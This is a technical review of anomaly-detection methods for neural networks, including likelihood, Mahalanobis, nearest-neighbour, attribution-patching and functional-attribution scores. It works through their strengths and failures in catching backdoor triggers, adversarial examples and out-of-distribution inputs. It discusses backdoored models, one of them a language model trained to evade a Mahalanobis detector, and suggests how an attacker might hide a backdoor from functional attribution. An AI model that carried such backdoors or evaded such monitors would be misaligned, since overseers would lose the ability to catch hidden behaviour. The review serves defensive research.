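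None of this explains why simple pictures in particular get high density. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found the same preference within CIFAR-10. One model's ranking of the test pictures by density had a correlation of 0.90 with their ranking by how small JPEG compression makes them. The preference doesn't come from simple training pictures, since a flow trained on a single, very complex picture still produced a ranking of the test set that had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.89 with that of the fully trained flow. One of the networks they tested, DINOv2, was an exception, which they attribute to the low resolution of CIFAR-10. They offer no final theory of the cause.

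Better generative models may not solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that a density depends on how the data are represented. Suppose brightness x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. If we record y = x² instead, the density becomes 1/(2√y), which is 5 where x is 0.1 and 0.56 where x is 0.9. The density is now nine times as high at the darker value as at the brighter one, although the data are the same.

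Some researchers still defend likelihood as a score. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, attribute its failures to computing it on pixels. They computed likelihoods on a pretrained network's internal representations and matched leading methods, though this turns likelihood into an activation-based score. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, perturbs each input before scoring it, with a stronger perturbation for inputs less similar to a stored collection of normal examples. This corrected the ranking even when the flow received meaningless noise instead of the picture. The comparison with stored examples must therefore account for much of the improvement, and a detector can make that comparison without a generative model.

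### Mahalanobis distance

*Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class average, relative to the normal spread in each direction. In 2018, Lee and colleagues introduced its use for detecting both adversarial and OOD inputs to deep networks.

1. Record the features φ(x) of every training example and compute the average μ_c for each class c.
2. Subtract the class average from each example's features and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from the differences. This matrix describes how much the features vary and how they vary together.
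3. For a new input, compute the squared distance to each class average, (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).
4. Use the smallest of these distances as the anomaly score.

Suppose two unrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.01. A shift of 2 in the first gives a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1, which is well within normal variation. A shift of 0.3 in the second gives 0.3²/0.01 = 9. The smaller shift is more suspicious because that feature normally varies so little.

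The Mahalanobis method assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested this assumption on image classifiers and found large violations in those where the score worked badly. The lengths of their feature vectors, for example, varied far more than the assumption allows. In one strong classifier, images with short feature vectors received low anomaly scores whether or not they were OOD. Even plain black images can pass as in-distribution, because they often activate the network only weakly.

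To fix this, they divide each feature vector by its length before computing the averages, the covariance and the distance. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so only direction matters. For the classifier just mentioned, this reduced the miss rate on NINCO, a carefully cleaned OOD dataset, from 58.2 to 31.3 per cent. It also reduced the number of failed tests on artificial images, such as noise, from 10 of 17 to none. Across 44 classifiers, the average miss rate fell from 42.5 to 34.9 per cent. Three did not improve, including two whose feature lengths were already close to what the Gaussian assumption predicts.

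Even with normalisation, an attack can leave the activations close to normal, a weakness that Lyons Keenan and colleagues see in all activation-based scores. In the two-feature example, suppose a trigger shifts the second feature by only 0.1, for a squared distance of 1. If the truck logit gives that feature a weight of 50, the logit rises by 5, which can easily change the answer. A shift of 2 in the first feature has the same squared distance, but it has no effect on the logit if that feature's weight is zero. The detector gives both inputs the same score because it does not use these weights.

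### Distance to nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour scoring doesn't assume that the classes have any particular shape. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) divide each training example's feature vector by its length and store the result. They scale a new input's features the same way and use the distance to the k-th closest stored vector as its anomaly score. They chose k = 50 for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures. With k = 1, a single mislabelled training picture could make similar anomalies look normal.

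Distance to the nearest example can reveal an unusual input that distance to the class average misses. Suppose one unnormalised feature has values near −3 for half of a class's examples and near 3 for the other half, so that their average is 0. An input at 0 then has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, although the nearest example is about 3 away. Sun and colleagues confirmed with a statistical test that their classifier's features did not follow a Gaussian distribution within each class.

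Unlike Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour distance does not adjust for how much each feature varies. A shift of 0.3 in a feature that rarely changes counts for less than a shift of 2 in one that changes often. Neither score is better in general. On CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis distance without normalisation missed 9.2 per cent of house numbers and 83.5 per cent of photographs of places, while nearest-neighbour distance missed 28.0 and 47.8 per cent. Both scores ignore the weights of the last layer and can miss the same triggers.

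The detector also has to store the examples. *ReMaD* (2026) rejects the method partly because comparing each input with them can take a lot of computation when the dataset is large. Sun and colleagues address this kind of concern, saying that approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of stored images.

### Whether these scores measure being out of distribution

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better formulas can't fix these scores, because a classifier learns only what it needs to distinguish its own classes. Logit-based scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which of its labels to give, and distance scores measure whether the features are unusual, but neither measures whether the input came from a different source.

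In one experiment, a classifier that could distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95 per cent accuracy was tested on pictures of dogs. Its training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped almost completely. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Another classifier, trained only on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

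Uncertainty can also mislead when an input is in-distribution. Many ImageNet pictures show objects from several classes, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. Li and colleagues found that logit-based scores separated these pictures from OOD ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Over 14 ImageNet classifiers and three OOD datasets, the average miss rate was 66.5 per cent for maximum softmax probability and above 60 per cent for energy. For a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, every logit-based score had a miss rate of at least 95 per cent on sentence pairs based on image captions.

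Li and colleagues tested how much information the features contain by training a linear classifier on the features of both normal and OOD pictures, although a real detector would not have the OOD pictures in advance. Even with features from a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on the hardest dataset was more than 0.05 below perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible for any feature-based method. That goes too far, because a non-linear detector might separate the pictures better and earlier layers may preserve differences that the final features lack. They also found that detection with Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average when they kept only the combinations of features that worked best for a given OOD dataset. Features chosen for one dataset made detection worse on others, so an operator who doesn't know which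 OOD inputs to expect can't make this choice.

The argument also applies to generative models. The probability that x is OOD depends on the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x), and p(x) is only the denominator. In one example, normal data follow a Gaussian centred on 0 and OOD data follow one centred on 2, both with a variance of 1. A perfect model of the normal data gives −2 and 2 the same density, and so the same score, although −2 is almost certainly normal. Scoring by this density gives an AUROC of 0.86. Ranking inputs by x gives 0.92, but requires knowing on which side the anomalies lie.

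The usual remedies also have limits. Some detectors measure how much a model's predictions would vary if it had learned slightly different weights. This variation shrinks as the training data grow, but OOD inputs don't become any rarer. Adding an "anything else" class has the same weakness as training a separate classifier on known anomalies. A classifier for keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters and mice. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier to be unsure on a broad set of outliers improved detection on most OOD datasets, but reduced accuracy by more than 10 per cent on altered or newly collected pictures of the familiar classes.

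In this critique, the goal is to detect whether an input came from a different source. An operator may care more about whether to trust the output, in which case flagging an ambiguous picture is useful even if it is in-distribution. This is a fair defence of uncertainty scores, but they still miss the dogs that a classifier confidently labels as trucks, and those outputs are wrong too.

### The case for using them anyway

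These scores take little compute and work with an already trained classifier. Confidence and energy require only the logits and a threshold. Mahalanobis distance also requires class averages and one matrix. The scores are also hard to beat on the standard image benchmarks, and Li and colleagues themselves describe maximum softmax probability as still highly competitive. The table gives average miss rates, in per cent, from Sun and colleagues for CIFAR-10 and from Müller and Hein for ImageNet.

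| Score | CIFAR-10, one classifier | ImageNet, 44 classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 57.7 | 52.7 |
| Energy | 38.0 | 53.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 37.9 | 42.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance, normalised | not tested | 34.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 29.2 | 48.9 |

In both columns, the paper's own method has the lowest figure. Energy's large advantage over confidence on CIFAR-10 disappears on ImageNet. The choice of classifier can matter more than the choice of score. With normalised Mahalanobis distance, the miss rate was 17.7 per cent for the best of the 44 classifiers and above 50 per cent for the worst. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) likewise reports that no method has consistently performed best across datasets and architectures.

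The benchmarks may also make the scores look better than they are. They usually take OOD pictures from a different collection, so a detector can pick up differences in how people gathered the pictures as well as in what they show. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* by searching ImageNet's own validation set for labelling errors. They found 655 pictures of things outside its thousand classes, such as a tropical fish labelled as an electric ray, and tried 21 scores on each of eight classifiers. Mahalanobis-type scores were best for six classifiers, but even the best pairing of score and classifier missed 64.4 per cent of the pictures, compared with 18.4 per cent for Müller and Hein's best result on NINCO. Some of this gap arises because the pictures are harder, since over half show a close relative of the class on the original label.

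Results outside image classification can be much worse. *MOOD* (2026) tested such scores in 264 settings on models that predict the properties of materials. Distance-based scores were the strongest group, as they often are for images, but every score not trained on OOD examples had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance.

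## Scoring an input by how the model produces its output

Distance scores can miss a small trigger because they ignore how strongly the output depends on each internal value. A detector can measure this dependence by changing part of the model and observing how the output responds. Attribution patching estimates the response to changes in the activations, one component at a time. Functional attribution measures the response to small random changes in the weights. Both methods base the anomaly score on how much the response for a new input differs from the responses for trusted inputs.

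### Attribution patching

The direct way to measure how much an output depends on a component, such as a group of neurons, is to replace the component's activation with its average over the trusted set, run the rest of the model and record the change in the output. This takes a separate run for every component. *Attribution patching* estimates all the changes from a single gradient computation:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂f/∂a.

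Here a is the component's activation on the new input, a′ is the replacement, and ∂f/∂a is the gradient of the output f with respect to the activation.

Suppose a component has the activation (2, 1), its average activation on trusted inputs is (0.5, 1) and the gradient is (0.4, −0.2). Replacing the activation with the average changes it by (−1.5, 0), so the estimated effect is −1.5 × 0.4 + 0 × (−0.2) = −0.6. If the effect averages −0.1 on trusted inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the new input's effect is five standard deviations below that average.

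The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate all the way to the replacement value. Suppose the output is really max(0, 0.4a₁ − 0.2a₂ − 0.3). It is 0.3 at (2, 1) and 0 at (0.5, 1), so the true effect is −0.3, half the estimate. This error does little harm if it is similar on trusted inputs, because the detector compares the new input's estimate with theirs. The error is more harmful when a trigger pushes a component far past the point where the output stops rising. The gradient is then zero, and so is the estimated effect, although removing the trigger would change the answer.

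Taking account of the gradient also has limited benefit when the rest of the model is linear. The trigger that Mahalanobis distance missed shifts a feature by 0.1, one standard deviation, and so raises the truck logit by 5. Ordinary variation in that feature also moves the logit by about 5, so the effect is one standard deviation from the average, just as the activation is. Attribution patching discards shifts in features that have no weight in the logit, which removes some false alarms, but it catches more anomalies than a distance score only if the gradient itself changes. If the logit's gradient with respect to this feature is 0.5 on trusted inputs and 50 when the trigger is present, the same small shift has an effect 100 standard deviations from the average.

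### Choosing what to replace

EleutherAI applied attribution patching to language models that answer yes-or-no questions. It used the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits as the output and estimated effects for every attention head, a component that passes information between positions in the text. The table shows EleutherAI's variants applied to the component above, assuming that the two coordinates are also the component's principal directions.

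| Variant | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | Effect of moving the whole activation to its trusted average | −0.6 |
| Principal components | Separate effects of moving it to the average along each of the directions in which it varies most | −0.6 and 0 |
| Gradient norm | Length of the gradient, without any replacement | 0.45 |
| Probe shift | Effect on the output minus the effect on a probe's prediction of the output | −0.1, if the effect on the probe is −0.5 |

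Mean ablation can hide effects that cancel each other out. If the activation were (2, 4), moving it to the average would change the output by −0.6 through the first coordinate and +0.6 through the second, for a total of zero. The principal-components variant keeps the two effects separate, using the top ten directions for each head. The probe in the last row is a linear model that EleutherAI trained to predict the final answer from an intermediate layer's activations. A large probe shift means a component affects the answer in a way this layer's probe doesn't capture.

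Each variant turns an input into a list of effects, which must then be converted into an anomaly score. EleutherAI tried Mahalanobis distance and the *local outlier factor*, which compares how isolated an input is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are. So these methods also measure distance, but in a space of effects. EleutherAI's activation-based detectors were more accurate on average than its attribution-based ones, although some of the latter depended less on the choice of layer.

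The choice of components also limits what such a detector can find. In a separate test, EleutherAI estimated how much one component affects the output through another by multiplying the change in the first component's output by the gradient with respect to the second component's input. It used pairs of prompts that differed only in the name that switches the model between its two ways of answering. On several tasks, the connection between the model's MLP blocks 30 and 31 seemed to play a large part in the switch. MLP blocks contain no attention heads, so patching only the heads could not have revealed this connection. The test isn't a detector, because it requires known examples of the anomalous behaviour.

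### Detection by critical paths

Software testers sometimes check which path an input takes through a program. *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea to image classifiers, defining a path as one neuron from each layer. Convolutional layers look for the same patterns at every position in a picture, and a "neuron" in these layers is one pattern's average activation. A network with five layers of 100 neurons each has ten billion paths, so Zhao and colleagues search for useful ones separately for each class.

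1. Choose a random path and record its activations on training pictures of the class.
2. Fit a boundary that encloses most of these values as tightly as possible.
3. Set a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of normal pictures, and measure the share of known anomalies that it flags.
4. Replace one neuron on the path with another from the same layer, and keep the change if the share rises.

The search repeats its last step for 5,000 rounds and is run 21 times per class. For a new picture, the class the classifier predicts determines which 21 paths to use, and those paths vote on whether the picture is normal.

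The score uses only the activations of very selectively chosen neurons. It doesn't use weights or gradients, so despite the name, it doesn't depend on whether the neurons on a path influence one another. The method will miss an anomaly that leaves the chosen neurons in their normal range.

The search for paths also requires examples of anomalies. Zhao and colleagues used adversarial examples to select paths for detecting adversarial examples, and a set of unrelated photographs to select paths for detecting OOD inputs. When they swapped the two sets of paths, those selected on adversarial examples detected OOD inputs about as well as the paths selected for that purpose. Those selected on OOD inputs were usually slightly worse at detecting adversarial examples, and in a few cases much worse. This suggests that the paths capture something more general than one type of anomaly, though it doesn't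 show that an operator could find them without any anomalies.

An earlier method by Qiu and colleagues came closer to describing a mechanism. It recorded the *effective path*, meaning all the neurons and connections that contributed positively to an answer, and flagged images whose path differed from the usual one for the class. Zhao and colleagues tested it on meaningless images that an algorithm had evolved to make a classifier confident, and it did about as well as guessing, with AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.54. Their explanation is that when the classifier confidently assigns an anomaly to a class, the anomaly's effective path is nearly the same as that of a real member. Knowing which parts of a model support an answer therefore isn't enough to tell whether the model reached it for an unusual reason.

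### Influence functions

Functional attribution compares inputs by how their losses respond to changes in the weights, and it doesn't require choosing components. It comes from *influence functions*, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to estimate how a fitted model would change if one training example counted slightly more.

Let L(w) be the total training loss at weights w, and let w* be the trained weights, at which L is lowest. Its *Hessian* H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Now give example i a small extra weight τ, so that training minimises L + τℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the loss on that example. At the new minimum the gradient must again be zero. If the weights move by Δw, this means that HΔw + τ∇ℓᵢ ≈ 0, so Δw ≈ −τH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ. The loss ℓⱼ on another input changes by ∇ℓⱼ · Δw, and dividing by τ gives the influence of i on j:

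influence = −∇ℓⱼᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ.

Suppose a model has one weight, the curvature is 4, and the gradient is 2 for example i and 1 for input j. The influence of i on j is −1 × 2/4 = −0.5, so counting example i more would lower the loss on j, which makes i *helpful* to j.

*Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes, 2019) uses this quantity to detect adversarial examples. Cohen and colleagues found that the most helpful training examples for an ordinary picture also tend to be its nearest neighbours in the network's activations, while for an adversarial example the two groups are often far apart. Their detector finds the most helpful and most harmful training examples for a picture, records their distances from it and their ranks among its neighbours, and passes these numbers to a classifier trained on normal and adversarial pictures. Against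 one attack on CIFAR-10, distance to the helpful examples alone worked almost as well as all the measurements together, with an AUROC of 0.998 for both. Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest that a simple threshold on this distance could replace the trained classifier. The method would still depend on activations, because it uses them to measure distance.

Influence functions are difficult to apply to neural networks because they require the inverse of the Hessian, H. The loss has no curvature in some directions, so H has no inverse. H is also enormous, with four trillion entries for a small image classifier with two million weights.

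### The Bayesian version

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse by considering many possible settings of the weights instead of one. Each setting w has a probability proportional to exp(−L(w)), multiplied by a prior, so settings that fit the data better are more likely. Giving example i extra weight τ changes this to exp(−L(w) − τℓᵢ(w)). The average loss on input j then changes with τ at the rate

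−(E[ℓᵢℓⱼ] − E[ℓᵢ]E[ℓⱼ]) = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ),

where E is the average over the settings. If settings that do well on example i also tend to do well on input j, the covariance is positive and example i is helpful to j. Estimating it requires only a sample of settings and the two losses at each of them.

To describe one particular trained model, Kreer and colleagues keep the sampled weights close to that model's weights, w*. They use a prior that favours weights near w*, which is equivalent to adding a penalty of γ/2 times the squared distance from w*. A larger γ keeps the samples closer.

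Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the influence estimates by retraining a CIFAR-10 classifier on many random subsets of its training data and checking whether influence predicted the resulting losses. The predictions were about as good as those from the best approximation of the classical formula. On a small language model they were worse, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of sampling the weights. Other results suggest that influence also identifies shared mechanisms, which predicting the effects of retraining doesn't establish. In a larger language model, the losses on "She" and the French "elle" were strongly correlated, and so were the losses on "3" and "three". The researchers also cite a study of a small model that had learned two kinds of arithmetic, in which influence separated inputs that relied on different internal circuits.

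### Functional attribution, step by step

Influence functions normally trace an output back to training examples with known labels. A defender who has downloaded a model may have neither the training data nor the right label for a new input. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore use trusted examples in place of the training examples, and the model's own label in place of the right one. If the model classifies a picture of an aeroplane with a trigger as "truck", the method uses the loss on "truck", because the aim is to find what supports that answer.

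They divide the available normal examples into a trusted set and a separate *sampling set*, which guides the changes to the weights. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the two sets are the same size.

1. Record the model's label for every trusted and new input.
2. Starting from the trained weights, take a noisy gradient step on a random batch from the sampling set.
3. Compute the loss of every trusted and new input at the changed weights, using the recorded labels.
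4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to build up a series of losses, or *trace*, for each input. The image experiments use 2,000 repetitions and discard the first 250.
5. Correlate each new input's trace with every trusted trace.
6. Combine the correlations into one number. A low number indicates an anomaly.

The noisy step changes the weights as follows:

w ← w − (η/2) [nβ · (average gradient on the batch) + γ(w − w*)] + √η · noise.

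The average-gradient term lowers the loss on normal examples, the γ term pulls the weights back towards their trained values, and the noise moves them in random directions. Here η is the step size, n is the number of examples in the sampling set, and β controls how strongly the steps favour a low loss. In practice, Lyons Keenan and colleagues use a variant that adapts the step size for each weight.

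Four made-up steps are enough to show the idea.

| Step | Trusted aeroplane | Clean aeroplane | Aeroplane with checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Correlation with the trusted aeroplane | | 0.99 | −0.17 |

The losses on the two ordinary aeroplane pictures rise and fall together because the model's answers to both depend on the same weights, such as those that detect wings. The third picture's loss jumps at step 3, when the noise happens to disturb the weights that detect the checkerboard.

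The simplest way to combine the correlations is to average them over the whole trusted set. This can go wrong when there are many classes, because a normal picture needs to resemble only one of them. Suppose a clean picture of an aeroplane has a correlation of 0.8 with trusted aeroplanes and 0.1 with each of the other nine classes, while a backdoored picture has 0.2 with all ten. If the classes are equally large, the clean picture averages 0.17 and looks more anomalous than the backdoored one. The alternative is to average within each class and keep the highest result, which gives 0.8 for the clean picture and 0.2 for the backdoored one.

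Two inputs can also have correlated losses simply because they have the same label. A network usually adds an adjustable constant to each logit, and raising the constant for "truck" lowers the loss on every picture that the model calls a truck, however it reached that answer. The loss on a backdoored picture that the model calls a truck will therefore have some correlation with the losses on real trucks. Lyons Keenan and colleagues prevent this in their offline version by never treating two inputs with the same label as close, but the effect remains in the online scores.

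They also tried replacing the ordinary correlation with a measure of agreement that penalises differences in the size of two traces. In the table, it would reduce the clean aeroplane's 0.99 to 0.58, because that picture's losses are higher and vary more than the trusted ones. The penalty can be useful because anomalous inputs, particularly backdoored ones, tend to have higher and more variable losses. They suggest one possible explanation, that small changes to the weights disrupt a planted mechanism more easily than the features used for natural images.

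For their OOD benchmark, they replaced the loss with a measure of how far the whole set of output probabilities moves from its starting point. A classifier often spreads its probability over several classes when given an OOD image, and the loss on the top label doesn't measure changes among the other classes.

### Covariance as a comparison of gradients

A simplified calculation shows when two losses will vary together. Near w*, the sampling set's loss is roughly a bowl, so its change is ½ΔwᵀHΔw, where H is now the Hessian for normal examples. Adding the pull towards w* gives each change Δw a probability proportional to

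exp(−½ Δwᵀ(βH + γI) Δw),

where I is the identity matrix. This is a Gaussian distribution with covariance (βH + γI)⁻¹. For small changes, an input with gradient g has a loss that changes by g · Δw. The covariance between the losses of two inputs with gradients g and g′ is then

gᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g′ = Σ gₖg′ₖ / (βhₖ + γ),

where the sum is over the principal directions of the bowl, hₖ is the curvature in direction k, and gₖ is the component of g in that direction. This is the classical influence formula, apart from its sign, with γ added to the curvature so that the inverse exists.

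A direction is *sharp* if it has high curvature, meaning that a small move along it quickly raises the loss on normal examples, and *flat* if it has little or no curvature. The samples spread out further in flat directions, so those directions get more weight in the sum.

In a model with one sharp direction (curvature 100) and one flat direction (curvature 0), setting β = 1 and γ = 10 gives weights of 1/110 and 1/10 in the sum. The covariance between the clean and trusted inputs in the table is 1 × 0.9/110 + 0.1 × (−0.05)/10 = 0.0077. Dividing it by the square root of the product of their variances gives a correlation of 0.88.

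| Input | Gradient (sharp, flat) | Variance of loss | Covariance with trusted | Correlation with trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | (1, 0.1) | 0.0101 | | |
| Clean | (0.9, −0.05) | 0.0076 | 0.0077 | 0.88 |
| Anomalous | (0.3, 1) | 0.1008 | 0.0127 | 0.40 |

The anomalous input has the higher covariance, so a detector using covariance would rank the two inputs in the wrong order. Correlation corrects this by dividing by the anomalous input's large variance. Lyons Keenan and colleagues likewise use correlation by default because inflated variance can dominate the covariance.

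The result also depends on γ. With γ = 1, the flat direction has about 100 times the weight of the sharp one, so the small flat components of the trusted and clean gradients, which hardly mattered before, now determine the correlations. These become 0.27 for the clean input and 0.73 for the anomalous one. With γ = 10,000, the two directions have almost equal weight and the correlations are 0.99 and 0.38. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tried a wide range of values on one backdoored classifier and found strong performance whenever γ was above 1,000.

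When γ is that large, the correlation is close to the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is much simpler to compute. In the main image experiments, γ is 10,000 and nβ is 100, so the average loss on the sampling set must have a curvature of 100 in some direction before that curvature has as much effect as the pull towards w*. Kreer and colleagues found that plain gradient similarity predicted the effects of retraining less well than their method, but that is a different task from detection. Lyons Keenan and colleagues don't compare their detector with gradient similarity, so it is unclear how much the sampling improves detection.

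### How far the score is independent of activations

Lyons Keenan and colleagues present the absence of any analysis of activations as an advantage, since attackers can disguise activations. But the gradients of a layer's weights contain its activations. For a fully connected layer, each weight's gradient is the activation entering through that weight multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to the neuron that receives it. If a and a′ are the activations entering the layer for two inputs, and d and d′ are the corresponding lists of derivatives, the product of the two gradients is

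(a · a′) × (d · d′).

Suppose a normal and a backdoored input produce the activations (3, 4) and (4, 3), which point in similar directions and have a dot product of 24. If the derivatives are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their dot product is zero, so this layer contributes nothing to the covariance when all directions have equal weight. The answers depend on different neurons, but a detector that used only the activations entering the layer would miss that difference. Functional attribution therefore adds information about how the model uses its activations. Its errors may still be related to those of activation-based detectors, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues leave measuring that overlap to future research.

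In a test, functional attribution detected the backdoor in a language model trained to hide it from a detector based on Mahalanobis distance. But the model wasn't trained to hide the backdoor from functional attribution. An attacker who knew about the method could try to train a backdoor whose gradients line up with those of normal inputs.

### Why planted mechanisms should lie in flat directions

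The theoretical case for functional attribution starts from the fact that a backdoored model must do well on clean pictures to avoid suspicion. Any change to the weights in a sharp direction raises the loss on those pictures, so a backdoor mechanism that used sharp directions would reduce accuracy and a tester would notice. The mechanism must therefore lie mainly in flat directions, while clean inputs have gradients in sharp directions, where normal answers are sensitive to the weights. If this separation were complete, every term in the covariance sum would be zero, and a backdoored input's loss would be uncorrelated with the trusted losses.

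In real networks the gradients overlap, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues derive a condition for partial separation. It uses the share μₖ = gₖ²/‖g‖² of an input's squared gradient that lies in direction k, which they call its *energy*. Two quantities follow from these shares:

- S = Σ μₖ/(βhₖ + γ) is large when an input's energy is in flat directions.
- B = Σ √(μₖμ′ₖ)/(βhₖ + γ) measures how much the energies of two inputs overlap.

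Let R be the trusted inputs' overlap B with clean inputs divided by their overlap with anomalous ones, and let A be S for anomalous inputs divided by S for clean ones. Detection succeeds if

R² × A > 1.

In the two-direction example, R is 0.79 and A is 9.9, so the product is about 6.2. Under this weighting, the trusted input overlaps more with the anomalous input than with the clean one. Detection works only because the anomalous input has so much energy in the flat direction.

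The condition assumes that the gradients of any two inputs have the same sign in every direction. Under that assumption, R²A is the square of the ratio of the clean correlation to the anomalous one. With the true signs in the example, this squared ratio is about 4.8, because the clean and trusted gradients have opposite signs in the flat direction. The assumption gives both correlations the largest values the energies allow, so an R²A above 1 doesn't guarantee that detection will work on real gradients.

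### The toy model

Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked this account on a network small enough to compute the whole Hessian. It has about 12,500 weights and classifies handwritten digits shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels. They first trained it on clean digits, then continued training with a faint noise pattern blended over 2 per cent of the pictures, which were all labelled "0". The finished model classified 93.5 per cent of clean digits correctly and answered "0" on 97.6 per cent of pictures with the pattern.

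The 208 sharpest directions held 90 per cent of the gradient energy for clean images, but it took 1,605 directions to reach the same share for backdoored images. The weight difference between the clean and backdoored versions of the model also lay mostly in flat directions. Gradients of clean images agreed in sign with those of trusted images more often than gradients of backdoored images did, especially in the sharpest directions.

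These measurements fit the theory, but R²A was only 1.15, just above the threshold of 1. Under the condition's assumptions, a clean picture's correlation with the trusted set would therefore be only 7 per cent higher than a backdoored picture's (√1.15 ≈ 1.07). The signs of the gradients should widen this gap. "Flat" is also relative here, because even the 1,605 directions are only the sharpest 13 per cent of the total.

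The two-stage training also favours the theory. Once a model classifies clean digits well, further training that preserves this ability has to make changes that affect clean digits as little as possible. A supplier who poisons the data from the start trains both behaviours together, without this restriction. The clean and trusted pictures in the test also all showed zeros, so their gradients are more alike than those of a varied trusted set would be.

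### Weights shared with normal answers

A mechanism in sharp directions need not damage accuracy on clean pictures. That accuracy depends on how low the loss on those pictures is at the trained weights, and sharpness is how quickly the loss rises when the weights change. The same weight can be essential to both clean and backdoored answers.

Suppose one neuron activates when a picture contains either wheels or a checkerboard, and a weight of 3 connects it to the truck logit. The model classifies real trucks correctly, so testing on clean pictures doesn't reveal the backdoor. Both the backdoor and the classification of real trucks depend on this weight. Changing it would worsen the model's answers for real trucks, so it is part of a sharp direction. Slightly changing the weights that detect the checkerboard makes no difference on clean pictures, because those pictures contain no checkerboard.

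The argument therefore applies to the part of a backdoor that recognises the trigger, but not necessarily to the parts that then produce the answer. The more of its computation a backdoor shares with normal answers, the higher its correlation with trusted inputs will be. Lyons Keenan and colleagues allow for overlap in their condition, but they measured it only in the toy model.

### Adversarial and OOD inputs

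The attacker's need to preserve clean accuracy can't explain where the gradients of adversarial or OOD inputs lie, because nobody plants a mechanism in the model to produce those errors. The toy model contained only a backdoor, so it provides no evidence about those gradients either.

The same reasoning suggests, however, that functional attribution will tend to miss some adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues showed that many attacks strengthen faint but useful patterns. Weights that detect useful patterns affect clean accuracy, so they should lie in sharp directions. An attack that works this way should therefore produce losses that vary with those of real members of the target class. An attack that exploits a quirk of one network, or an unusual combination of weak features, is more likely to produce an unfamiliar gradient.

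OOD inputs have no characteristic gradient either. An image of a house number that the model classifies as a ship because of its edges may have a gradient like a real ship's. But if the classification comes from a mixture of features that never occurs in normal images, the gradient can point in almost any direction.

A different argument covers adversarial and OOD inputs. For the usual classification loss, the Hessian is approximately a sum of outer products of gradients, one for each normal example and possible label, so its sharp directions are largely those in which normal gradients point. An input that the model processes in the usual way will have much of its gradient in these directions, while one whose output depends on the weights in a new way will have more of it outside them, whether or not anyone planned this. This argument is weaker than the one about planted mechanisms because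 it predicts detection only for inputs whose outputs depend on the weights in a new way, and it doesn't imply that this is true of every adversarial or OOD input.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues detected adversarial and OOD inputs fairly well in their own tests, though they describe the evidence as preliminary. These results support the method more than the theory. Supporting the theory would require measuring where the gradients of these inputs lie, as the researchers did for the backdoor.

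### Limits of the approximation

Even for backdoors, Lyons Keenan and colleagues treat the calculation only as geometric intuition. They acknowledge that the Gaussian approximation is "not strictly valid" for neural networks, because it assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction. The pull towards w* makes the inverse exist but doesn't give the loss this shape. They still expect the sampled covariance to remain meaningful without the approximation.

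The linear approximation to each input's loss is also least reliable where the theory most needs it. Kreer and colleagues give the next term in the covariance, which for two losses with Hessians Hᵢ and Hⱼ is

½ tr(HᵢΣHⱼΣ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Suppose two losses are both at their minimum in a direction where each has a curvature of 1 and the weights have a variance of 0.1. Their gradients are zero, so the simple formula gives no covariance, but this term gives 0.005. The two losses do vary together, because both rise whenever the weights move in either direction.

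With more data, the total curvature in sharp directions grows and the samples stay closer to w*, so the linear term comes to dominate. A completely flat direction has no curvature, so the variance there stays at 1/γ however many examples the defender has, and only a larger γ reduces it. A planted mechanism is supposed to lie in these flat directions.

The calculation also assumes that the trained weights w* minimise the loss on the examples that guide the sampling. The image experiments take these examples from the test data, which the model was not trained on, so w* is unlikely to be an exact minimum for them. The samples can then drift towards weights with lower loss on these examples, and some of the shared movement in the losses will come from this drift.

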